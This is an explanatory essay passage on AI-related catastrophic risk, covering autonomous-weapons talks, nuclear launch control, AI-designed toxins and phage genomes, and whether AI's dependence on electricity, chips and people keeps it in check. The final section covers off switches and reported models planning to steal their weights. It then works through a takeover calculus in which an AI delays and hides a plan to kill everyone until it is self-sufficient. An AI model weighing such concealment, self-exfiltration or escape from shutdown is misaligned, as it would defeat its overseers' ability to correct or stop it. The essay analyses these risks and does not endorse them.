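News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without human intervention. It uses sensor data and a description of the target, so the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. Some autonomous weapons don't use AI at all. A remotely piloted drone may leave the selection and attack of targets to its operator. In an intermediate case, a pilot might pick out a vehicle on a screen and let the drone's software follow it for the last few hundred metres.

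It is hard to say how often such weapons choose their own targets in current wars. Public information doesn't always show how far people were involved in a particular attack, according to A News. In August 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* called these weapons "already a reality". But ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules*, a news report from the same month, notes that neither the UN nor the Red Cross had confirmed their use on the battlefield. According to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, activists say that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few places but aren't yet widespread.

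Diplomats in Geneva have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On September 4, 2026, a group of government experts reached consensus on elements of a possible agreement. According to the group's chair, in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, these elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, require human judgement and control, and include measures to reduce risk and provisions on accountability. They also require that users be able to understand the weapon's likely effects.

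At the same meeting, Austria's delegate complained that a few countries had forced last-minute deletions and changes. Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions. He said that each state should decide how to exercise human control, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that international humanitarian law is meant to limit. That could be true if the weapons were more accurate than frightened soldiers, but it would depend on how well the software distinguishes civilians from combatants in uncontrolled conditions.

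The treaty's review conference ended early on November 21 with a two-year mandate for experts to develop an agreement, and they can recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that most countries wanted binding rules but the United States and Russia opposed them, and that some delegations wouldn't accept the word "negotiate". Decisions require consensus, so any country can block a deal. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Existing humanitarian law still applies to autonomous weapons, but there are no rules specific to them yet, and there may be none by 2028.

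### Who can launch nuclear weapons

The Geneva talks are about conventional weapons, so they don't settle anything about nuclear launch, but states have made political statements about it. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France said they would keep human control over every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

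If governments keep to them, these statements rule out Bundy's exception, but no inspector can check the software in another country's command bunker. The 2024 statement also covers less than the 2022 one, which includes the word "informing" and so covers the information that leaders receive. A president with full control of the launch decision can still be relying on a faulty display, as American officers were in 1980.

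The Soviet Union came closer than this to automatic launch with Perimeter, a system it developed in the 1980s out of fear that an American strike might kill its leaders before they could respond. Under certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions and no contact with the leadership, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos. The National Security Archive calls this "semi-automatic". One argument for it is that a leader who knows retaliation will happen anyway is under less pressure to act on a doubtful warning. But it left the last human check to a few officers who would have been cut off from everyone else, with very little information to judge whether the system was wrong.

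### From an error to a catastrophe

There is good evidence that the first two steps from a narrow system's error to a nuclear war can occur. Warning systems have reported attacks that weren't happening, with causes as varied as test software, a cheap chip and sunlight. Armed forces have then started engines and launched aircraft before anyone knew whether the attack was real.

Next, someone who can order a launch has to believe the warning. The closest thing to evidence of this is a story in the memoir of Robert Gates, who later became US defense secretary. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a call at three in the morning saying that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then a second call saying there were 2,200. He was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and was a minute from calling the president when a third call told him that other warning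 systems showed nothing. Gates heard this from Brzezinski, and sources disagree about the date. The National Security Archive places it in November 1979, and Kimball (2019) in June 1980. Even if every detail is right, Carter would still have had to agree to strike back.

The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same alarms could have gone much worse during a crisis or alongside a Soviet missile test, and that defence officials blamed cheap chips and careless individuals when the design of the command system was at fault. This seems right, but it relies on inference about events that didn't happen. The casualty figures are also hypothetical. Russia Matters cites a Stanford professor's estimate that a full nuclear exchange in 1983 could have killed about a hundred million people on the first day and perhaps a billion within months. That would easily be a global catastrophe, though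 the estimate doesn't show that humanity would have died out.

The argument that autonomous battlefield weapons could cause a global catastrophe relies on even more inference. A drone that misidentifies a target can kill the people nearby, but to cause harm on a global scale, it would probably have to hit something that belonged to a nuclear power when that country was ready to believe the attack was deliberate.

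If a machine had authority over nuclear weapons, a false alarm could lead to a launch much more easily, because no official would have to believe the alarm first. An official's belief in the false alarm is the step for which the evidence is weakest.

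## Narrow models that design molecules, proteins and genomes

A protein-design program can help someone who wants to hurt people, even when it works exactly as its makers intended. It only outputs a string of letters, and a person decides what to do with it. The program can therefore contribute to harm without being connected to anything, whereas a false alarm is dangerous when someone has connected the warning system to bombers or missiles.

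Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call this a misuse risk because the danger comes from what a person intends. Off switches and better objectives do little against it. There are so many design models because they are useful research tools, and nobody builds them to create Robbins's superbug.

### What goes in and what comes out

A biological design model is a neural network trained on biological data. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, give AlphaFold as an example in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, after training on about 200,000 proteins whose shapes laboratories had already determined. Other models generate proteins that don't exist in nature.

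Genome models work with DNA written as a string of the letters A, C, G and T. According to *A comprehensive survey of genome language models in bioinformatics*, a model called Evo has 7 billion weights and was trained on 2.7 million microbial genomes. It predicts what comes next in a sequence, one letter at a time. In *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*, researchers gave Evo part of a well-known bacterial gene to see if it could fill in the rest.

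Evo is narrow in competence. It can't discuss its designs in English, order DNA or run an experiment, and its only action is to add another letter to a sequence. But there are 4^5,000 possible sequences of 5,000 letters, or about 10^3,010, so nobody can check them all and remove the dangerous ones. AlphaGo's possible outputs are all harmless, but a DNA sequence might describe something that is harmful once somebody builds it.

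### Forty thousand molecules

In 2020, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in North Carolina, got an invitation to speak at a Swiss conference about how people might misuse its kind of software. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, then used the company's program, MegaSyn, to search for toxic molecules. MegaSyn generates and scores possible drug molecules, and the company normally used it to avoid toxic ones.

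In less than six hours on a 2015 Mac, the program generated 40,000 substances, including known chemical weapons and many new molecules that it rated as more toxic than the nerve agent VX. Urbina, Ekins and colleagues described the exercise in a 2022 journal commentary.

To steer away from poisons, the program already needed a way to estimate how poisonous a molecule is, and the same estimate can steer it towards them without any new skill. The program also did what the researchers wanted, unlike the boat that went in circles because its objective was misspecified.

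The 40,000 molecules were only predictions. Ekins and Urbina were uncomfortable with the results and stopped there, so nobody made or tested any of the molecules. Some may be harmless, and others may be impossible to make. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, says past weapons programs repeatedly showed that what looks possible in theory may not work in practice. She thinks it could be premature to regulate such software before anyone shows that it makes weapons easier to develop. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thinks that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up weapons development.

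Poisons don't multiply, so the harm they do depends on how much someone makes and spreads. The National Academies accept that existing tools can design toxins but expect the threat to stay local. Local harm could still be severe, and a large enough release could cause a regional disaster, but neither would be close to a global catastrophe.

Expert advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the international treaty banning these weapons, found in the organisation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI tools could reduce the time and expertise needed to design toxic chemicals. They also found that the same tools could help the organisation anticipate new threats that aren't on the treaty's lists.

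### Sixteen working viruses

A virus can do more damage than a poison because it copies itself. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the nonprofit Arc Institute announced that they had used AI to design complete, working viruses. The study appeared in *Science* in August 2026.

In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues used versions of Evo to write genomes for bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect only bacteria. Their template was ΦX174, a small phage that infects the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Its genome was the first DNA genome to be sequenced, in 1977, and biologists know it so well that they can easily spot anything new in a variant. The researchers also left viruses that cause disease out of the training data, according to Science News' *AI generated its first working genome*.

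The Decoder's *Stanford and Arc Institute scientists used AI to design new viruses* (2025) reports that the team made 302 of the designs as DNA and exposed them to *E. coli*. Sixteen, or about 5%, worked. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, Simon Clarke of the University of Reading notes that three outcompeted the original phage, ΦX174. Mixtures of the new phages also killed bacteria that had become resistant to ΦX174, an ability that could help treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

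Simon Jackson of Waikato University points out that half of the working phages had picked up mutations, so natural evolution probably improved some of the designs. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* reports that the phages were more than 90% similar to known ones.

Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist in Barcelona, thinks the low success rate makes genome models less risky than chatbots, because someone has to test the designs one by one. How much protection this gives depends on how hard the tests are. If each design has an independent 5.3% chance of working, the chance that at least one of *n* designs works is

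1 − 0.947^*n*

which reaches 95% at about 55 designs. That is no great obstacle when a test only involves a dish of harmless bacteria. If only one design in a thousand worked, it would take about 3,000. Longer genomes are harder still. CAS, a scientific information service, notes that as genomes get longer, the number of designs to build and test rises much faster than the cost of computing them.

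Tests in a lab dish also can't show how easily a human virus would spread through a city. This seems a better reason than the 5% figure to doubt that the phage result applies to pandemics.

The National Academies had concluded earlier in 2025 that no available tool could design a virus from scratch. The phage study weakens that conclusion but doesn't quite refute it, since the researchers started from a template. The Academies were also mainly concerned with viruses that could cause epidemics. To design one, a model would have to predict how ill the virus makes people and how well it spreads. Those traits depend on many parts of the virus and on the person it infects, and the data linking them to genetic sequences are scarce and full of errors. AlphaFold's task was much easier, because laboratories can measure a protein's shape directly and had been doing so for decades.

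The Academies recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which the government decides in advance which developments should prompt a closer look. One of their examples is a model that could predictably generate a new virus able to replicate. Sixteen successes in 302 attempts may not count as "predictably", but they are close enough that waiting for a higher success rate would defeat the strategy's purpose.

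*AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, from the international vaccine alliance Gavi, says the study doesn't show that AI can design a pandemic virus. In a commentary quoted in CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University write that it is now possible to compose viral genomes with AI, but there is no governance in place to steer this ability safely. They think nobody should use these methods to generate viruses that infect people, animals or plants.

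### From a design to mass harm

A design on a computer can't make anyone ill. For it to cause mass harm, somebody has to complete a chain of steps, and a design model affects mainly one of them:

| Step | What has to happen | What a narrow design model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Somebody wants to harm a great many people | Nothing |
| Design | They settle on a molecule or organism | Speeds up the search, and may find things that people would have missed |
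| Synthesis | They turn the design into something physical that works | May reduce the number of candidates they have to test |
| Production | They make enough of it | Nothing directly |
| Release | It reaches many people | Nothing |

Suppose somebody already has the intent, and has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding at each of the other four steps. These numbers are made up, but they show how the chain works. The chance of completing it is

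0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. A perfect design model would make the second step certain and raise the chance to one in 1,000. That is ten times as high, which is a serious increase, but the other three steps would still stop 999 attempts out of 1,000.

The increase would be much smaller for someone using a known poison or germ, because they wouldn't need a new design. A design model matters most to a group that can manage the later steps and wants something worse than what already exists. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* similarly distinguishes between chatbots, which might allow more people to attempt an attack, and some biological tools, which could make the worst possible attack deadlier.

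A contagious virus would also change the last two steps, because it would multiply and spread by itself. This is the main reason genome models belong in a discussion of global catastrophe and toxin design mostly doesn't. But the evidence for this worst case is still indirect, as nobody has shown that a model can design such a virus. Even a global catastrophe need not be existential.

Researchers often order DNA from specialist companies, many of which voluntarily screen orders, so a supplier may notice a harmful design before synthesizing it. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found that screening software missed some AI-designed versions of harmful proteins, and then helped update it to catch more of them.

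### The trial with 153 novices

Some of the best evidence on the practical steps comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In summer 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory near Boston. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus they had to make was a type that doctors use to deliver gene therapy.

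The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to work with the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Neither group received any laboratory training except in safety.

The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

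The models did seem to help with parts of the work. When growing human cells, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a language model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 (a slight disadvantage) to 2.62 (a large benefit). Both groups said that YouTube had helped them most, probably because hand techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

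This result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants were beginners, and a trained biologist would be better at spotting a model's mistakes. General models have also improved a lot since the summer of 2025. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, so the work would have been harder without their help.

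The trial also tested general language models, not design models. A genome model could have given the participants a sequence, but they already had the sequences they needed, and most lacked the skill to use them. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the design step, but it does show how hard the later steps are for beginners, since about 93% of the participants without AI failed even though they had all the materials they needed.

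Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University makes a similar point about toxins in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*. He takes the risk seriously, but says that turning an AI-generated sequence into a useful amount of working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. This is probably the best argument against alarm, though it is much more reassuring about a lone amateur than about a government laboratory, which may already have all four.

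This reassurance could also weaken over time. The OPCW's advisers found that automated laboratories, where machines carry out experiments that people can order remotely, are still mostly in advanced research centres. But these laboratories are becoming commercially available, and they reduce the need for hands-on skill. The National Academies think that future improvements in them may ease the building and testing steps, which design models do little to help with.

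### Thirteen tools marked red

In *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to identify the existing tools that deserve the most attention. They found 1,131 tools through scientific papers, expert suggestions and targeted searches, narrowed these to 367 that might be at the frontier of the field, and chose 57 for close assessment. These covered eight kinds of work, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the automation of experiments. They scored each tool on what it could contribute to misuse and on how mature and available it was.

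RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and another 15 "Amber", meaning they need case-by-case review. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action. Some of the red tools can predict how a virus might mutate to escape people's immunity, which is information that vaccine designers also want.

The figure of nearly a quarter applies only to the 57 tools assessed, though people sometimes cite it as the share of all biological AI tools that are dangerous. The researchers picked these 57 partly because they were so advanced, so the share among all 1,131 could be much lower. The index also rates what a tool could do if misused, not how likely misuse is. Still, more than 60% of the red tools are open source, and nobody can recall a tool once it has been widely copied.

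Assessments from 2026 disagree somewhat about how fast the technology is changing. In *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), published by NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, experts saw continued refinement but no fundamental shift. The models still did badly on cases unlike their training data, and especially at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) expresses more concern. It describes language models as already able to give meaningful technical guidance throughout the engineering of a pathogen, and cites controlled trials in which AI helped people with modest scientific backgrounds. The novice trial is a reason for caution about that claim, because guidance that improves someone's plan may not improve their laboratory work.

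The larger change may come from combining narrow tools with general AI systems. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, interviewed in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, expects biologists to send their questions to general AI agents, which would run many narrow tools and explain the results in ordinary language. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, thought this combination important enough to examine separately in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026).

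If Moulange is right, a design model's narrowness will protect people less than it does now. At present, someone has to know which tool to use, how to run it and what its output means. A general agent could supply that knowledge without any change to the design model. The agent still couldn't grow cells or run a factory unless someone had also connected it to an automated laboratory.

### The same models in defence

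All of these tools are useful, and restricting them would also lead to deaths. Vaccine researchers told the National Academies that AI had sped up their work on stabilising the coronavirus's spike protein, which many COVID-19 vaccines use to train the immune system. They added that they still had to test many designs. AI also helps engineers adapt harmless viruses to carry gene therapies, and it can help health agencies spot outbreaks sooner. The OPCW's advisers expect it to make chemical detectors faster and more sensitive.

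A defender with a design model also has more to do after the design step, because a vaccine needs trials, a factory and a way to reach people. So the model mostly saves both sides time on design. Defenders have far more laboratories and trained staff, and they can work openly. Attackers can choose when to act, and they don't have to show that their product is safe. It isn't obvious which side gains more, and the answer may differ between a toxin that harms people within minutes and a virus that takes months to spread.

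### Rules that look for general AI

Some proposals would permit narrow AI tools while barring general ones. Such a rule would permit every system in the RAND index that does only one kind of task, including those marked red. A design model needs only one skill to be useful to a weapon maker, who can supply the others, so the rule's premise that a system with few skills can do little harm is mistaken.

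Rules based on computing power could miss these tools for a different reason. Governments have considered or introduced reporting requirements for models trained with very large amounts of computing power, because the amount used is a fairly good guide to what a chatbot can do. GovAI says it's an open question whether the same holds for biological tools. Zakaria notes that researchers can build many of them with modest computing power and open data, and that the 57 most advanced come from 24 countries. The usual safety measures for chatbots don't transfer well either. A chatbot can refuse a request that it recognises as dangerous, but a genome model's input is only a string of letters, which doesn't show what the user plans to do with the output.

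A rule could instead be based on the data used to train a model. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, and his colleagues propose restricting access to data that would teach a model how to make viruses spread more easily, cause worse disease or resist treatment. The restrictions would have tiers, like those laboratories use for dangerous germs, and ordinary biological data would remain available to everyone. This fits the National Academies' view that new datasets are an early sign of new abilities.

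Leaving dangerous viruses out of the training data might not be enough, however. Allison Berke of RAND told Scientific American that researchers don't yet know how training data translate into abilities. A model trained without a particular dangerous virus might still be able to infer it from related ones. Evo's developers left out the viruses that worried them, but they did so voluntarily, and other people have already trained the openly available model further for their own tasks.

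## Whether needing electricity, chips and people keeps AI systems in check

AI systems need electricity, chips and people to maintain them, which many people find reassuring. In a 1951 radio talk, the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested that people might keep thinking machines in a subservient position "by turning off the power at strategic moments". But he thought that even if this worked, people would feel greatly humbled as a species.

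The argument that needing electricity, chips and people keeps AI systems in check relies on two claims, that people can switch off a system that misbehaves and that a system that destroyed the people who maintain it would also destroy itself. A company can switch off a program even if the program has no model of what electricity is, but the prospect of self-destruction can restrain only a system that foresees it and has a reason to avoid it.

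### Switching a system off

People can often switch off an AI system. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that if a model runs on known machines, people can disconnect it, take away its permissions or shut down the hardware.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all its customers. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day. So a company can withdraw a leading model from all its users for weeks. But the controls only concerned who could use the models, and it would be harder to withdraw a model that was actively working around its operator.

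Sienicki and Sienicki list three conditions that must hold for an off switch to be enough. People must identify the dangerous activity in time, it must be confined to components they can reach, and stopping it must not create a greater hazard. AlphaGo met all three conditions. Knight Capital's staff could easily reach their faulty router, but instead of disconnecting it, they looked for the cause. An open-source protein-design program fails the second condition because nobody knows where all the copies are.

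People also delay using the off switches they have. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* describes a rocket that stayed outdoors as a storm approached because moving it would have delayed the launch. By the time a hurricane was clearly coming, it was too late to move the rocket. The article also describes a hypothetical OpenAI engineer who discovers that GPT-4 is secretly preparing to copy itself across the internet. The engineer would have to turn off ChatGPT and several separate services that other companies use to access the model, in more than one data centre.

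*Can we just pull the plug?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that companies don't like to turn off their sources of revenue. It says that when companies saw models planning to steal their own weights, they found reasons to dismiss each incident, for example that the model was too incompetent to succeed. Such a reason may well be correct the first few times, but a company could give the same reason when it is false. Customers who rely on a service will also resist losing it.

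The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a developer to do so. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that there would be no single button in a government building, and that an order could start with a milder step than a full shutdown, such as reducing a system's computing power. One possible trigger is unintended AI behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

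Knight's router lost more than four times that amount, but the bill wouldn't have covered it. The bill applies only to systems developed with over $100 million worth of computing power, and only if the company earns at least $500 million a year from the technology. Those thresholds would exclude most narrow systems, however much damage they could do.

### What a running system needs

The claim about self-destruction depends on how long a system could keep running unattended. The most detailed estimates for electricity come from *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, a response to a reader's question. In it, Una draws on many months spent in power station control rooms to work out what would happen if the staff vanished within a few hours. The table combines these estimates with what the rest of the equipment requires.

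| What the system needs | Why it stops | Roughly how long it lasts unattended |
|---|---|---|
| Coal power station | Nobody refills the coal bunkers or answers the alarms | Many shut down within 12 to 18 hours |
| Gas power station | The pipeline loses pressure | 1 to 3 days |
| Nuclear power station | A fault requires an operator's response | A few days to a week |
| Hydroelectric dam | A component fails | Days or weeks |
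| The grid as a whole | Failing plants bring down others | Mostly dark within 24 hours |
| Cooling | Pumps and fans lose power | As long as the electricity, unless a part breaks |
| Network | Equipment along the route loses power | As long as the electricity, unless a part breaks |
| Chips | They wear out | 5 to 7 years |

Without operators to constantly balance supply and demand and isolate faults, the grid would fail before most power stations did. A dam may have weeks of water behind it and still be unable to deliver power to its users. Data centres have batteries and backup generators, but people have to refill the fuel tanks.

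These are rough guesses about North America, from a time when coal supplied about half of US electricity. Una expected wind and solar power to keep only a few very small sites going, and there is much more of both today. According to National Geographic, a well-designed microgrid (a small local network with its own solar panels, wind turbines and batteries) could supply reliable power with little human control. A data centre with its own microgrid might keep running long after the public grid failed.

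Preparation would help even without solar panels. With some warning, Una's power workers could separate the strongest parts of the grid from the rest and turn off alarms that shut plants down for minor reasons. Coal plants typically keep 45 to 60 days of fuel on site, and a nuclear plant might run for a year or more before refuelling. An AI system that planned ahead and controlled the right equipment could presumably take some of the same steps. The estimate that power would be lost within a day therefore fits a sudden, unplanned disappearance of the staff much better than an event that a capable system had prepared for.

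Chips last much longer than an unattended grid, but they are far harder to replace. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a supply chain in which the leading firms at several stages have almost no substitutes. The Dutch company ASML is uniquely important for the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC for making advanced chips. A few Korean and American firms supply the fast memory. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) adds that chipmaking also needs specialised software to lay out billions of transistors, and materials such as ultra-pure silicon wafers, gases and polishing compounds. To replace its own chips, an AI system would have to do all of this alone, which no company or country does.

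It might not have to do so quickly, though. A system that outlived humanity would have every chip on Earth, including unused ones. If a fifth of its chips failed each year and it couldn't replace any, it would still have 0.8^6, or about 26%, of them after six years. If it had meanwhile learned to do the same work with a quarter of the computing power, it could still do as much as it did at the start. Spare parts for generators and cooling systems would probably run short before chips did, and installing them requires physical work.

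### The argument that killing everyone would be suicide

In 2022, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a very powerful AI would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, replies that both sides can lose a conflict, because AI depends on electricity, chips and people. If everyone died suddenly in a world like the present one, the power stations would stop and the chips would eventually wear out. The AI would probably have doomed itself, so killing everyone would not give it lasting power.

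The article then answers four objections:

- The AI could work out how to do everything itself. Perhaps, but it couldn't be confident without practice, and it would be gambling its whole future on skills it had never tested. Good robot hands wouldn't settle the matter, since most people have good hands and still need years to learn a trade.
- It could practise first. People would find that easier to notice than a hidden intention, because running a chip factory or a power grid is hard to conceal.
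- It could force or persuade the right people to help. It would need the cooperation of everyone with the relevant skills, in many countries, which is much harder than winning over a chosen few.
- It might not care whether it survives. But the picture assumes an AI with long-term goals, which it would have to survive to pursue. An AI without such goals would also have less reason to kill everyone in the first place.

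The answer about practice is the weakest of these because it depends on people being alarmed to see an AI learning to run a chip factory, when they might be paying for exactly that. A reader also objects in a comment that the article makes no attempt to solve the AI's problems from the AI's point of view, and so misses obvious partial solutions such as stockpiling parts.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI would have a 1% chance of sustaining itself if it killed everyone now and an 80% chance after years of preparation, but there is a 50% chance that people would discover the plan and stop it in the meantime. Waiting gives it a 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% chance of success, compared with 1% if it acts now. If discovery were 99% certain, waiting would give it only a 0.8% chance, and acting at once would be slightly better. So needing people gives a far-sighted AI a good reason to delay, as long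 as it has a decent chance of keeping its plan hidden, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to leave people in charge.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, also treats survival without people as a requirement for causing extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he writes that his team looked for ways an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or climate change, and found extinction very hard to achieve, though not impossible. A germ that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The AI would have to keep hunting for isolated survivors after society had collapsed, without human support. It would also need to aim for extinction, control the necessary physical systems, and get people to help while hiding what it was doing.

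Vermeer, who considered only human extinction, concludes that an AI that lacked any of these four things would fail, and that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. But a nuclear war that left survivors could still be a global catastrophe, and an AI wouldn't need to survive the war to start it.

### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, proposed a test for when AI systems would no longer depend on people. They would have to form a self-sufficient AI population, meaning a set of AI systems and supporting machinery, including chips, power plants, factories and robots, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

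To keep running without people, AI systems would have to use robots to maintain power lines and buildings. They could at first run more copies of themselves on their existing chips by making their software more efficient. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from the wafers and construct buildings to house them. To keep growing for centuries, they would also have to find new materials when old ones ran out and protect themselves from rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

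Cotra's definition depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. An AI that knew how to repair a power station wouldn't qualify if human engineers still did all the repairs and there were no robots on site. She expects the gap between having the skill and having the machines to use it to be short-lived, because AI companies and chip makers would rush to automate their work once AI could do it. She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

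The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance of this happening within twenty years below 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation in Asterisk magazine, Cotra and Lee try to find out why their estimates differ so much.

### Robots, repairs and know-how

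Cotra and Lee disagree first about what is wrong with today's humanoid robots. Cotra notes that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands a year, and suspects they are of little use mainly because their software isn't good enough. If so, better AI could make the existing robots useful quite suddenly. Lee thinks the bodies are a problem too. A human hand has many touch sensors and moves precisely, and picking something up without crushing it is harder for a robot than dancing.

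Lee's stronger point is that robots need frequent repairs. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and break down after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. He compared this with Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunch. The robots worked well when he visited six years earlier and needed no great breakthrough, but they still aren't everywhere.

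Cotra asks whether one could simply extrapolate if production of good robots began to double every year. Starting from 10,000 a year, factories would have made about 10 million robots after ten years and about 160 million after fourteen. That is close to Lee's guess that it would take ten to twenty years to go from a working prototype to at least 100 million robots. But the number of robots at work also depends on how long each one lasts. Factories that make five million a year can keep 50 million at work if each lasts ten years, but fewer than 100,000 if each lasts a week and nobody repairs it.

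Chipmaking also depends on know-how that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of workers in Taiwan each know things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge because automating the work is profitable, or that AI will learn well enough to start from the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

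Clara Collier, who led the conversation for Asterisk, raised a problem with the first reply. A chip factory is an obvious target for automation, but it relies on thousands of less profitable activities further up the supply chain, which nobody may bother to automate. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots could do this work because they wouldn't need special training for every job. She compared them to language models, which learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time from one broad body of training data.

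Lee instead expects that in most workplaces a cheap specialised machine will do 95% to 99% of a job and a person will do the rest, such as unloading the self-driving truck or fixing the robot. The remaining work could still require a great many people because it is so spread out. For example, if a mine in Chile supplies something essential, somebody has to be at that mine.

Neither of them has much direct evidence. They agree that the cost, number and durability of humanoid robots over the next few years would be informative, and Cotra would also like a detailed count of who does what in the whole chain. *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) offers something like an inventory. It lists 21 technologies that AI would need to sustain itself, from self-repair to finding raw materials, and concludes that full independence could take more than a century without human help. Its difficulty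 ratings came from language models of that time, so they are weak evidence about robots.

Lee seems to have the better case on the robot route, since motors will still wear out and mines will still be far away however much software improves. But he concedes that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a solution eventually. Part of Cotra's confidence comes from another route, in which very advanced AI skips humanoid robots and invents tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks those would take decades to develop. Nobody has built such machines, so neither seems to have good grounds for confidence about the date.

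### Fewer people, and less say

Dependence on people can shrink long before it ends. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) makes this point about machines in space, which might at first import the parts they couldn't make, then import fewer over time. The same could happen on Earth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that people will help build the first capable general-purpose robots, with AI designing the robots and managing the workers. Once robots could do almost all skilled work, industry could keep growing without more human labour.

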